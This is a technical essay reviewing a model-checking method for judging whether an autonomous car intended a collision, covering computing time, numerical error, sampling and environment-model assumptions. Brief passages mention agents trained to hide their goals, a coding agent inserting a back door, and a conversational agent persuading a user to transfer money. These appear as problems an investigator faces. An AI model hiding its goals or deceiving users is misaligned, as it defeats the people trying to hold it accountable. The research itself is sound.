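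Whether the computing time matters depends on how long the investigator can wait. Analysing 21 traces in the car study took 318 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to the number of states, a second pedestrian would extend it to 3.6 days and a third to almost ten years. Investigators can easily wait a few days after an accident, and a computer with more memory is easy to find. The calculation is therefore practical, though inconvenient, for a short stretch of road with one or two other road users, but not for an ordinary busy junction modelled at the same level of detail.

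### Where the method spends its time

One run of value iteration produces a value for every state in the model, so a long trace need not take more computation than a short one. Three computations per model are enough, one each for the highest probability, the lowest, and the probability under the agent's own policy. The last is the easiest because a fixed policy leaves no actions to compare.

The counterfactual traces add work because their changed settings also change the transition probabilities. Making a new model for each trace takes less computation than putting all the settings into a single model as extra variables. In a single model, the two ends of the wet stretch would have 21 whole-metre values each and the truck would be either there or not, which gives 882 combinations and about 106 million states, without counting the degrees of slipperiness and caution. Each separate model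 needs three computations, so 21 traces need 63 and the 100 traces of the careless car need 300. The highest and lowest probabilities do not depend on the agent, so an investigator who compares three cars on the same traces can compute them once per model and needs five computations for each model instead of nine.

The analysis so far assumes that the agent has no memory. If its action also depends on the past, the model must record whatever the agent remembers. According to Cano Córdoba, computing the agent's probability then takes *μ* times as much computation for a memory with *μ* possible contents. If a car remembers how many seconds ago it last saw a pedestrian, from zero to nine, this takes ten times as much computation. A memory of twenty yes-or-no facts multiplies the amount by about a million. The highest and lowest probabilities take no more computation than before, because some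 policy without memory attains each of them.

That last statement holds when the comparison includes all policies. The car study excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is near, a rule that is easy to enforce by deleting the forbidden actions from the relevant states. The thesis also mentions comparison policies that satisfy progress properties, which can be rules about whole runs, such as that the car must usually arrive on time. Whether a policy obeys such a rule depends on how its actions in many states combine, so deleting single actions cannot enforce it.

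In the two-stage example, suppose that the comparison policies must bring the car to the crosswalk fast at least half the time, because anything slower would hold up traffic. A policy that always brakes at "far" arrives fast only one time in five, so it is excluded. A policy that always coasts there arrives fast seven times in ten, and the lowest probability of a collision it can achieve is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A policy that brakes there at random four times in ten arrives fast exactly half the time and can lower the probability to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The highest probability is 0.62 whether or not policies may act at random. The car's own probability of a collision is 0.27, which gives a quotient of 0.15 if the comparison policies must be deterministic and 0.26 if they may act at random. With a lower threshold of 0.25, the first quotient counts as low and the second as inconclusive.

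Linear programming can solve the problem if policies may choose actions at random, but random choices are an odd standard for a car. Requiring deterministic policies means searching through combinations of actions, which can take far longer. It is also unclear whether a rule about the whole journey still applies in full when the comparison starts halfway along the trace.

Model checkers handle rules of this kind as queries with several objectives. For example, Storm can find the longest expected duration of the board game among policies that win at least 60 per cent of the time. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) introduces MOPMC, a checker for such queries that can run on graphics processors. On larger models, it scales better than the widely used checkers Storm and PRISM. According to the paper, nobody has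 adequately tested how computation time grows with the number of objectives.

### The missing minutes

If each call takes less than a second, the 63 computations for 21 traces should take about a minute at most, but the measured average was more than five times that.

| Traces, including the original | Total time (seconds) | Added since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 53 ± 16 | 53 |
| 11 | 147 ± 42 | 94 |
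| 16 | 227 ± 32 | 80 |
| 21 | 318 ± 64 | 91 |

Cano Córdoba and colleagues name the processor, the memory and the model checker (Tempest), but they do not break down the time. The program may have called the checker separately for each state in a trace. With six states per trace, as in the plots, this makes 378 calls at an average of 0.84 seconds, which fits "generally under one second". If so, most of the time was avoidable, since one call could have served all six states. Alternatively, the remark about single calls may cover only the solving. The checker must first build the list of states from the description, which Andriushchenko and colleagues note can take significant time. The program may also have had to discard candidate traces that were impossible or didn't end in a collision.

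The first batch was also faster than the later ones, even though it included the original trace, and its average agency was unusually low. Both results would make sense if the program had examined more candidates in later batches and kept those with high agency, which the method permits. However, the paper describes the sampling as uniform, and the times vary so much between runs that the difference in time may be partly chance.

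### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration approaches the true probability from below, so the tool needs a rule for when to stop. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) reports that for roughly a decade, tools stopped once the values changed by less than a small threshold from one round to the next. But the change can also be small when the values are converging slowly and are still far from the true probability.

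Suppose a car circles a block looking for a parking space. On each lap it hits a pedestrian with probability 0.001, finds a space with probability 0.001, and otherwise goes round again. Both endings are equally likely, so the true probability of a collision is 0.5. The first round of value iteration gives 0.001, and each later round adds slightly less than the one before. The remaining error is always 500 times the next increase. A tool that stops when the increase falls to 0.0001 therefore reports about 0.45, which is off by 0.05, although a user might expect an error of about 0.0001 from the threshold.

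The intention quotient uses three such numbers, and each can fall short by a different amount. If the most dangerous policy takes many laps to cause harm and the agent's policy acts quickly, the computed maximum may be lower than the agent's own probability, making the quotient greater than 1.

Sound variants of value iteration guarantee that the result is within a stated distance of the true value. Interval iteration runs a second sequence of values that starts too high and comes down, so the true value always lies between the two sequences, and it stops when they are close enough. For the circling car, the upper values start at 1, and the gap takes about 2,300 rounds to shrink to 0.01. If a policy can stay in a loop forever, for example because the car can wait, the upper values never come down from 1, since waiting preserves whatever value the state already has. The algorithm has to find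 such loops and treat each one as a single state.

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes another procedure with the same kind of guarantee. The method in *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) runs the ordinary algorithm, then guesses an upper limit slightly above the result and checks whether it holds. If not, it resumes iterating. In theory this might never end, but it ended on all the applicable models in a standard benchmark collection. At that time, several model checkers still used unsound value iteration by default because the other sound methods took more effort to implement.

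Soundness now adds very little computing time. On the board game, Volk and colleagues measured 0.018 seconds for optimistic value iteration and 0.015 for ordinary value iteration, and the two results agreed to six decimal places. The sound methods do not cover rounding errors, which arise because computers store most probabilities with a limited number of digits. *Optimistic Value Iteration* excludes these errors from its guarantee. One remedy is to store every number as a pair of bounds, which roughly doubles the memory needed.

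### How errors affect the quotient

How much precision does the method need? Suppose that each of the three probabilities may be wrong by up to *ε*. Write *e*agent, *e*min and *e*max for the three errors and *q* for the true quotient. Subtracting the true quotient from the computed one gives

shift = [*e*agent − (1 − *q*) × *e*min − *q* × *e*max] / computed agency

The true quotient lies between 0 and 1, so the two weights, 1 − *q* and *q*, add up to 1. The numerator can therefore be at most 2*ε* in either direction. The computed agency can also be smaller than the true agency by up to 2*ε*. Together these give

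shift ≤ 2*ε* / (agency − 2*ε*)

as long as the agency is greater than 2*ε*. The same bound holds for a whole trace with its average agency, because the errors in the numerator and the agencies in the denominator both add up over the same number of states.

On the original trace of the car study, the agency was 0.18. With *ε* = 0.01, the quotient can shift by up to 0.02 / 0.16 = 0.125. The reported quotient of 0.73 could then belong to a car whose true value is anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.86, on either side of the upper threshold of 0.75. (If 0.18 is the computed agency and not the true one, the formula for the shift gives a slightly better limit of 0.111.)

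| Agency | *ε* = 0.000001 | *ε* = 0.001 | *ε* = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.000004 | 0.004 | 0.042 |
| 0.18 | 0.00001 | 0.011 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.042 | 0.667 |

If the algorithm is sound, Storm's default precision of one in a million makes numerical error irrelevant at any agency high enough to count as evidence under the method. Neither the paper nor the thesis states the precision used in the car study, and a loose setting could have affected the results. When Volk and colleagues relaxed Storm's precision to 0.1, the computed probability of winning the board game was 0.58 instead of 0.63. At an agency of 0.18, an error of that size in the agent's probability alone would change the quotient by 0.28.

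The agency is also sensitive, since its error can be as large as 2*ε*. In the car study, the agency barely reached its threshold, so a small error could have made the analysis run another batch.

### Sampling instead of computing

To reduce the computation, Cano Córdoba suggests using statistical model checking instead, which estimates probabilities from simulated runs. He accepts that it is less precise and notes that others have used it to validate parts of autonomous driving systems.

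For the agent's own probability, the suggestion works well. Once the policy is fixed, one can simulate the car repeatedly from a given state and count the collisions. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share is likely to be from the true probability. With *n* independent runs, the chance of an error of *ε* or more is at most 2 × exp(−2*nε*²). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

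*n* = ln(2 / 0.05) / (2*ε*²)

For an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 18,444 runs, regardless of the number of states. A simulator only has to produce the next state, not list every possible state, so two extra pedestrians make each run a little slower but don't change the number of runs. The inequality also assumes the worst case, and roughly 750 runs would be enough if the true probability is about 0.02.

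Precise estimates require many sampling runs, because halving the error takes four times as many. An error of 0.001 requires about 1.8 million runs, and Storm's default precision would require almost two trillion. The confidence level also applies to each estimate separately. Twenty-one traces of six states require 126 estimates. For all of them to be within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 43,000 runs each. The total of 5.4 million runs is still feasible with a fast simulator.

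The highest and lowest probabilities are harder to estimate by simulation, because there is no single policy to simulate. With three actions in each of 120,000 states, the number of deterministic policies has more than 57,000 digits. Simulating only some of them gives a biased answer. Suppose 100 policies all lead to a collision with probability 0.5, and we simulate each one 100 times. The highest of the 100 observed collision rates will typically be about 0.62 by chance. Using the highest and lowest rates as the maximum and minimum probabilities would suggest an agency of about 0.25, when the true agency is zero.

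Searching for the most dangerous policy and then running new simulations of it removes this bias, but the search may miss the true maximum. The agent's quotient would then be too high, and a car would look more intent on a collision than it is. If the search missed the most careful policy, the quotient would be too low.

Most methods that come with a guarantee therefore sample transitions instead of policies. In the usual procedure, as Kueffner and colleagues describe it, the algorithm runs the system, counts how often each action leads to each next state, and derives an interval for every transition probability. It then solves the model twice, with the most and the least favourable values in the intervals, to get upper and lower bounds on the highest reachability probability. If the bounds are too far apart, it collects more runs and recomputes them. The result is "probably approximately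 correct", meaning that it is within *ε* of the true value with a chosen confidence.

Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier methods of this type did not provide that guarantee. These methods used the full error allowance every time they recalculated the intervals, and stopped when the result looked precise enough. If an interval is right 95 per cent of the time at a sample size fixed in advance, recalculating it as more samples come in will eventually give an interval that misses the true value. Kueffner and colleagues instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however often one checks and whenever one stops. Their implementation needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. A confidence sequence for the average quotient could also correct for the repeated checks in the intention method's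 counterfactual loop.

The guarantee still holds only if the algorithm can return the system to its initial state and choose its actions freely, including dangerous ones. When the target set is a collision, this limits the algorithm to simulators. It must also know which transitions are possible, or at least a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. Without this knowledge, no finite number of runs is enough for the guarantee. For example, someone who tosses a coin forever will eventually see heads with probability 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it is not, but no finite series of tails can rule out that heads is possible but very rare.

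These methods address a different problem from Cano Córdoba's. They are for models whose transition probabilities are unknown, and most of them still build the whole graph of states, so they need about as much memory as an ordinary model checker. The intention method assumes that the analyst already has the probabilities, so there is no need to estimate them by sampling. The newer algorithms could still reduce the computation because they concentrate on the parts of a model that affect the answer. Kueffner and colleagues update their bounds locally as they sample, without constructing the full intermediate model, and follow earlier work that explores known models only partially. The reduction depends on how many states the best and worst policies can realistically visit.

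An investigator with a large model can therefore simulate the agent and compute only the two extremes. If the extremes are exact, sampling error affects the quotient only through the agent's simulated value, and shifts it by at most *ε* divided by the agency. For the original trace of the car study, this bound is 0.056 with 18,444 runs from each state. Distinguishing a quotient of 0.73 from the threshold of 0.75 would require a sampling error below 0.0036, or about 142,000 runs per state.

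## What must be known about the environment and the agent beforehand?

Every calculation so far has started from a complete model of the road. A good accident recorder shows what the car did and what happened next, so an investigator with enough recordings of similar situations could estimate the agent's own reachability probability without this model, by counting collisions.

The highest and lowest probabilities can't come from such recordings, because they depend on actions that the agent never took. Suppose the car from the two-stage example, which always brakes when it arrives fast, has driven up to the crosswalk a million times. Its log gives an excellent estimate of the probability of a collision after braking at "fast", which is 0.3. But the log contains no case of coasting there, so it is equally consistent with a collision probability of 0.3, 0.8 or 1 after coasting. Another million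 approaches would not help, because a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The investigator has to get the missing probability from elsewhere, such as the physics of tyres or tests of other cars, and put it in the environment model.

The method needs six inputs in all. In the car study, the researchers supplied every one of them.

| Input | Choice in the car study | What the method assumes |
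| --- | --- | --- |
| State variables and actions | Position and speed of the car, position of the pedestrian, five features of the surroundings; brake, accelerate or coast | They cover everything the agent can use or do and everything that affects the outcome |
| Transition probabilities | Designed by the researchers | They are right for every action in every state, including other people's reactions |
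| Target set | Car and pedestrian within 5 metres | It contains exactly the states that count as the event |
| Comparison policies | All that do not stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres | They are fair alternatives and include the agent's own policy |
| Counterfactual variables | The five features of the surroundings | Changing them leaves essentially the same accident |
| Agent | A hand-written driving rule | It is a memoryless policy on the model's own states |

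In a real case, only the manufacturer could supply the agent itself, and the two sides would probably dispute the other five inputs.

### States and actions

A policy can only react to differences that the state records. In the car study, the state includes the pedestrian's position but not their direction of walking, although Cano Córdoba lists the pedestrian's velocity among the variables that a model of such an accident might contain. The model therefore represents a pedestrian walking into the road and one turning back by the same state if they are in the same place. A real car that tracks movement would treat them differently, and no policy on these states could reproduce that. Adding the pedestrian's last step as a variable would fix this but make the model up to five times as large.

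The list of actions matters just as much. The car in the study can't steer, so if the real car could have swerved, the computed minimum is too high. In the two-stage example, the car that brakes at "fast" has a quotient of 0 because 0.3 is the lowest probability available. If swerving would have reduced the probability to 0.1, the quotient for the same driving would be (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or about 0.29.

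A state can also include information the agent could not have had. The pedestrian's position is part of the state even when the truck hides the pedestrian, so the policy that sets the minimum can brake for someone no driver could have seen.

### People as chance

For every state and action, someone has to supply the probability of each next state, and an error there carries over into the reachability probabilities. For the car study, neither the paper nor the thesis gives the probabilities of the possible effects of braking, or any measurements behind them. (The thesis does validate a car model in an earlier chapter, on automated parking.)

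The published size of the model is also hard to reconcile with its rules. If the car and the pedestrian move at the same time, a state can have about 30 transitions, because the car has three actions with two possible resulting speeds each, and the pedestrian has five possible moves. The published totals average little more than three transitions per state. Perhaps the program makes the two take turns, or ends the run at a collision. Neither description mentions such a rule, so an outsider could not rebuild the model from the text.

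The probabilities for the pedestrian's movements are the most doubtful. In the model, only the agent chooses actions, and everyone else is part of the environment and moves by chance. Cano Córdoba argues that this is reasonable for judging a single agent, because it makes no difference to the agent whether another road user follows a sophisticated policy or a random process, as long as the transition probabilities are accurate.

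The argument holds if the other person's behaviour depends only on the current state. The pedestrian can still react to the car, because the state includes the car's position and speed. But real pedestrians also react to what the car did before. In a doctoral thesis, Tzigieras (2025) describes how pedestrians form and update beliefs about an automated vehicle's behaviour as it approaches, and notes that the mechanisms are still unclear. A pedestrian who has watched a car slow down for three seconds may step out, but might have waited if the car had sped up to reach the same speed at the same place. The model in the car study treats both cases as one state.

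In the two-stage example, suppose that pedestrians who see the car fail to brake at "far" become more careful, which halves both collision probabilities at "fast". The model then needs two versions of "fast", one for each earlier action. The most dangerous policy still coasts everywhere, but its collision probability falls from 0.62 to 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.34. The minimum stays at 0.06, so the agency is 0.28 instead of 0.56. An investigator who left out the pedestrians' memory would overestimate the car's agency by a factor of two.

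Extra variables can represent what a pedestrian has just seen, though they add states to the model as usual. They don't help with what people learn over months. *A Utility Maximization Model of Pedestrian and Driver Interactions* (2021) treats the driver and the pedestrian as adapting to each other, and either may end up yielding. If every car of a certain make drove as carefully as possible, local pedestrians might learn to walk out in front of these cars. The computed minimum would then be too low, because it is based on pedestrians who have not learned this.

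Treating other agents' choices as random also rules out some questions. If two autonomous cars block each other's way out and a pedestrian is hurt, an analysis of either car treats the other's choices as random. Cano Córdoba leaves such cases aside, including what philosophers call responsibility voids, in which a group should answer for an outcome that none of its members intended.

### Which states count as the event?

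Both works define a collision by the condition |*x*p − *x*c| ≤ 5 or |*y*p − *y*c| ≤ 5, where *x* is the position along the road in metres, *y* is the position across it, and p and c stand for the pedestrian and the car. Because of the "or", a pedestrian 28 metres ahead of the car but nearly in line with it counts as hit. For a car in the middle of the road (*x* = 30, *y* = 8), the condition covers 726 of the 976 possible pedestrian positions (74 per cent). With "and", it would cover 121 (12 per cent).

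The "or" may be a misprint. Taken literally, it counts a pedestrian as hit whenever a car drives past, however far to the side the pedestrian is standing. Almost any car that drove the length of the street would then reach the target set, leaving very little agency to measure. The study reports plenty of agency, and a quotient of only 0.14 for the safe car, which is hard to explain if the program used the printed condition.

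Even with "and", the target set would include near misses, such as passing 4 metres from someone waiting at the kerb. A high quotient would then be evidence that the car aimed to get close to the pedestrian, which is a weaker charge than aiming to hit them. The condition also does not include speed, so a touch at 1 metre per second counts the same as an impact at 5 metres per second.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much the choice of event matters. Six small neural networks that drive a simulated taxi all complete two jobs with probability 1. Four never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel on the way, while the other two do so with probability 1. An investigator who checked only whether the taxi completes its jobs could not distinguish the six networks.

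The fuel rule concerns what happens on the way to a state, but the intention method as defined only accepts sets of states. The investigator can work around this by adding a variable that records whether the taxi has ever broken the rule, then including every state where it has in the target set. However, the investigator has to think of this before building the model.

### Choosing the policies for comparison

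Without a rule like the car study's ban on stopping when no pedestrian is nearby, even a careful driver would look dangerous compared with a car that never moves and so rarely hits anyone. In the two-stage example, the most careful policy has a collision probability of 0.06 and a quotient of 0. If the car could also park at "far" with no risk of a collision, the minimum collision probability would be 0 and the same policy would have a quotient of about 0.10.

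The rule's stated purpose is to exclude "unreasonably slow-moving cars", but as written it only forbids stopping. On the dry part of the road, a car can vary its speed between 1 and 3 metres per second along the whole street without breaking the rule. The minimum in the study may therefore come from a car moving at roughly walking pace.

The study does not exclude any dangerous policies, so the maximum comes from a car that does all it can to hit the pedestrian. One could argue for comparing the car only with kinds of driving that a manufacturer might sell. If we exclude policies that coast at "fast", the most dangerous remaining policy coasts at "far" and "slow" and brakes at "fast", as the car in the example does. The car's quotient at "far" then rises from 0.375 to 1, although its driving has not changed.

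The agency also falls to 0.21, so the usual threshold of 0.5 would prevent a verdict from this state. Still, the example shows that the quotient can only be interpreted relative to the comparison set. To test whether a car aims at pedestrians, the set has to include policies that do, because they define what full effort looks like. With the narrow set, the quotient instead measures whether the car's policy is among the more dangerous of the acceptable ones.

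### Deciding what may vary

The investigator also decides which variables may change in the counterfactual traces, and within what ranges. Cano Córdoba and colleagues gave the car's speed as an example of a variable worth changing, but their formula requires each changed variable to keep one value throughout the trace, and a braking car's speed varies. The thesis avoids this conflict by restricting the method to surroundings that stay fixed. An investigator who wants to know whether the car would have hit the pedestrian at a lower speed then needs a human expert or the distance-based method, which lets any variable differ a little from the original trace.

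The ranges need justification too. In the car study, four of them are centred on the original values, but the truck can only stay or disappear, so the view is clearer in about half of the sampled traces than in the original. Sampling each variable separately also ignores connections between them. For instance, people may hurry across the road when it rains, so slippery roads and careless pedestrians would occur together more often than in the sample.

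Agency depends on these choices, so each side could benefit from influencing them. A manufacturer could ask for ranges in which the road is always icy and the driver powerless, which would keep the agency below its threshold. The other side would prefer ranges with a dry road and a clear view. Cano Córdoba wants everyone involved to agree on the thresholds beforehand, and it would be sensible to agree on the ranges beforehand too.

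### Where environment models come from

The car study's model is written by hand, which is still the usual way to get a model that a checker can read. Such models can describe more than streets and grids. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) encodes ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark for treating sepsis in intensive care, and computes hard bounds on the achievable outcomes. The intention method needs the same kind of bounds. However, the benchmark was already an MDP and was small enough to check exactly. After an accident, somebody would have to build the model from scratch.

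Cano Córdoba and colleagues hope for better models from realistic driving simulators and from digital twins, which are virtual copies of particular physical systems. A simulator produces next states without listing their probabilities, so the investigator has to divide its positions and speeds into intervals and estimate the probabilities by repeated trials. For the car study's 120,000 states and three actions, 738 trials for each combination would take about 266 million simulated steps, which a fast simulator could manage. By Hoeffding's inequality, any single estimated probability would then be within 0.05 of the simulator's true value with 95 per cent confidence. But the resulting model would reproduce the behaviour of the simulator's pedestrians, which somebody also had to write or learn from data. Similarly, a digital twin may describe a car's brakes very well without describing how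 the person in front of the car will behave.

Another option is to learn the model from data. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) reviews methods that learn a simplified model together with a measured abstraction error, which limits how far the model can differ from the real environment. He points out that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume that the data stay the same or that the agent has explored every state.

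Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot trained in the main corridor of a warehouse. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut, and its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain none of the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified. The intention method would constantly have the same problem, since the most dangerous and the most careful policies may both lead through states that seldom occur in ordinary driving. Data from normal traffic contain few attempts to hit people, for example, so a small average error on those data doesn't guarantee that the computed maximum is accurate.

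Delgrange proposes what he calls foundation world models: lasting, reusable models of open environments that carry a measure of their own reliability. When an agent meets something new, a language model would write a small program describing it in a modelling language that checkers can read. A verifier would test the program and report any errors, and the language model would revise it. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not include a working system. For an investigator, the remaining difficulty is that a verifier can find contradictions in a program, but only observations of the real road can show that its probabilities are wrong. (A model recovered from the agent itself would describe what the agent expects, which may be something else again.)

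*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) provides some evidence on whether an investigator could skip the formal model and ask a language model directly which action would have been best or worst. Gross and Spieker described seven small environments in words, asked three open-weight language models about them, and marked the answers against exact results from the model checker Storm. The questions included which action is best, which is worst, how likely success is, and which of two states is safer. On questions selected to be difficult, Qwen3.5 scored 0.85, Gemma 4 31B 0.70 and the very small Gemma 3 1B 0.43, compared with 0.51 for random answers.

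Even the best of the three had scores ranging from 0.99 on a river-crossing puzzle to 0.59 on a scheduling task, so its average is a poor guide to any particular environment. Gross and Spieker also warn that rewording a description can change the scores. They could mark the answers only because they had a formal model, which the investigator in this situation lacks.

### Turning a neural network into a policy

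The last input is the agent, which must be a policy on the model's states. The agent in a trained car is instead a neural network that turns sensor data into control signals. Both the 2023 paper and the thesis list translating such a network into a policy on the model's states as an unsolved practical need.

For small networks that take the state as a list of numbers, the tool COOL-MC already builds a model of the agent's behavior. Starting from the initial state, it feeds the state's numbers into the network and takes the action with the highest output. It then adds every state that can follow this action and repeats the process for each one. The result is a Markov chain, a model with no choices left in it, which Storm uses to compute the reachability probability. States that the agent never reaches are left out, and the size of the network hardly matters because the tool only uses its outputs.

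This procedure supplies only one of the three probabilities. Computing the highest and lowest probabilities also requires the actions that the network did not choose. Each counterfactual trace starts from other states, so the tool must also query the network there.

Small conventions can affect the result. If the network selects an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC uses the first available action in alphabetical order. For a car that can accelerate, brake or coast, that would be "accelerate". If an analyst enforced the car study's comparison rule by deleting the braking action wherever it could stop the car too early, COOL-MC would treat a network that chose to brake there as if it had chosen to accelerate.

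If the car's network works from camera images, many images can fit the same positions and speeds, and the car may brake for one and not for another. Its behaviour is then not a function of the state, so the investigator has to generate many images for each state and record how often the car takes each action. Those frequencies model the car as a policy that acts at random, which may hide the one detail, such as the colour of a coat, that explains what it did.

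If the manufacturer won't hand over the network, one can train a substitute to imitate the recorded behaviour, or infer the reward that best explains it. Cano Córdoba mentions both options and insists that the result must be accurate before anyone uses it to hold an agent accountable. He also notes that researchers have trained agents to hide their goals, which could make the inferred reward wrong.

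### Language models as policies

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC to language models by adding an encoder and a parser. The encoder turns the state into a prompt with an explanation of the task and a request for an action. The parser searches the language model's response for a valid action and uses a default action if it finds none. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

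The experiments tested five small open models on three tasks. In the first, a taxi must not run out of fuel. In the second, someone crosses a frozen lake, a grid of 16 squares with holes in the ice, and moves in the intended direction only one time in three. In the third, a trader must avoid bankruptcy. The table gives the probability of the bad outcome for each model and, for comparison, for a conventional network trained by reinforcement learning.

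| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading. Its policy reached only four squares, with ten possible transitions between them. These counts fit an agent that always tries to move up from the top row and so slides along the edge forever. Like the parked car, such an agent stays safe but never reaches the goal.

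The lake example again shows how much the choice of comparison policies matters. Gross computed in his later paper that the highest possible probability of reaching the goal is 0.822, so a walker who maximises the chance of arriving will still fall in about 18 per cent of the time. The conventional network is as safe as possible compared only with other walkers who try equally hard to arrive. If the comparison includes Mistral's policy, the network's quotient for falling into the water is about 0.18.

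The results apply to the language model together with its prompt and parser. In the taxi task, the prompt gave the position and fuel level but left out the passenger, who is part of the state. DeepSeek's model also gave two unusable answers in a taxi run with only six states. If an investigator used the same procedure to look for intention, the default action that replaces an unusable answer would count as the agent's choice.

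Gross and colleagues note that their method covers only memoryless policies in small tasks, and that it requires the language model to give the same answer whenever it is given the same state. They fixed the random seeds to ensure this, because the software they used did not reveal the probabilities of the possible next words. In ordinary use, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so a check with one fixed seed covers only one of the many policies it might follow.

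The method is also slow. Llama took about a second per state in the trading task. At that rate, a model with as many states as the car study's would take 33 hours. DeepSeek's model, which writes out its reasoning first, took 15 minutes per state in the lake task, so it would need more than three years for the car study.

In his 2026 paper, Gross avoids most of this delay by having a language model read the formal description of the task and write all the weights of a small neural network, which then acts as the policy. Two much stronger language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each did this three times for each of three tasks. A program rejected some faulty answers and requested new ones, but all 18 networks reached the highest possible probability of success before the language models were given any optimal actions or results from the model checker. The largest environment model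 in the study has 16,496 states, and the policies are again memoryless.

The written network always gives the same answer, so anyone can repeat the check. But it stands in for the language model only if the network is what runs. A network that a chatbot writes for a task is no evidence of what the chatbot would do if it performed the task itself.

Some of these networks give a reason to be careful with counterfactual traces. Two of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's three taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39 per cent of all states, but still completed both jobs with probability 1 because their mistakes did not affect the outcome from the initial state. Gross also gave six taxi networks a third job, which they had not been designed for. Four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. A policy can thus succeed in the situations it was designed for and fail just outside them. A counterfactual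 trace may put the agent in a situation it was not designed for, and bad behaviour there may only reflect that lack of preparation.

### Agents that browse, write code or talk to people

A language model's answer depends on everything in its context, so a memoryless policy for a text-based agent would need the whole conversation as its state. There are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so hardly any state would occur twice, and nobody could estimate transition probabilities by counting how often one state follows another.

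The car had three actions, but a conversational agent can send any message. Suppose an investigator asks whether the agent intended to get a user to transfer money. The maximum would be the success rate of the most persuasive series of messages anyone could write to this user, which no one knows how to compute. The minimum is easier to compute, since an agent that never replies persuades nobody. But this raises the same problem as the parked car, so the investigator would have to decide how helpful a comparison policy must be.

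A user's behavior is also harder to model as random than a pedestrian's at a crosswalk, because the user remembers earlier conversations, guesses what the agent is trying to do and changes tactics. A website may change between visits, or respond through another agent with its own aims.

Some target sets remain simple. For example, whether an agent deleted a database depends on which files exist afterwards. A target set for deception is harder to define because it depends on what someone came to believe, which the log doesn't contain.

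An investigator could try to simplify the problem by limiting the model of a coding agent to, say, 20 kinds of command. Ten steps then allow about 10 trillion sequences, but a model checker might cope because many of them lead to the same files and can share a state. However, "edit a file" would be a single action in such a model, so fixing a bug and inserting a back door would be indistinguishable.

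## How far can an error in the environment model change the verdict?

One wrong number in the environment model can change the verdict. In the two-stage example, a car that arrives at the crosswalk fast and brakes there hits the pedestrian with probability 0.3. Suppose the investigator enters 0.7 instead, perhaps because the tyre data came from a wetter road. The car under examination still coasts everywhere except at "fast", where it brakes.

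| At "far" | Braking at "fast" hits with probability 0.3 | Braking at "fast" hits with probability 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| This car | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Maximum | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Agency | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Quotient | 0.375 | 0.854 |

The 2023 paper's test for single states uses only the quotient. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, it is inconclusive in the first model and gives evidence of an intention to collide in the second.

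The three probabilities change by different amounts because the policies behind them differ in how often they brake at "fast". This car arrives fast in seven runs out of ten, so adding 0.4 to the probability of a collision after braking at "fast" adds 0.28 to its total. The most careful policy arrives fast in only two runs out of ten, so the minimum rises by 0.08. The most dangerous policy never brakes at "fast", so the maximum stays the same. If late braking hardly helps, a car that relies on it is almost as dangerous as one that never brakes, and its failure to brake early looks like aiming for the collision.

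### What happens along the trace

For the trace "far, fast, hit", the same error raises the quotient from 0.20 to 0.41 / 0.58, or about 0.71. In both models, the car does all it can to avoid a collision at "fast", so its quotient there is 0. But the agency at "fast" falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the state that provides the strongest evidence in the car's favor loses most of its weight.

The trace still doesn't produce a finding of intention, since 0.71 is just below the upper threshold. The average agency also falls, from 0.35 to 0.19, or from 0.53 to 0.29 excluding the collision itself. When the collision is excluded, the error changes the result from evidence of non-intentional behaviour to no verdict, so the investigator goes on to counterfactual traces in the same faulty model.

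If the accident happened by way of "slow" instead, the error raises the trace's quotient from 0.54 to 0.90, even though the car never entered the state with the wrong probability. Checking only the probabilities along the recorded route would miss the error.

### Wrong numbers, missing variables and merged states

A wrong transition probability for one action in one state affects only the policies that take that action there. If coasting at "fast" hits the pedestrian with probability 0.5 and not 0.8, only the maximum changes, falling from 0.62 to 0.41, which raises the car's quotient at "far" from 0.375 to 0.6. This car never coasts at "fast", so nobody could have found the mistake in its logs.

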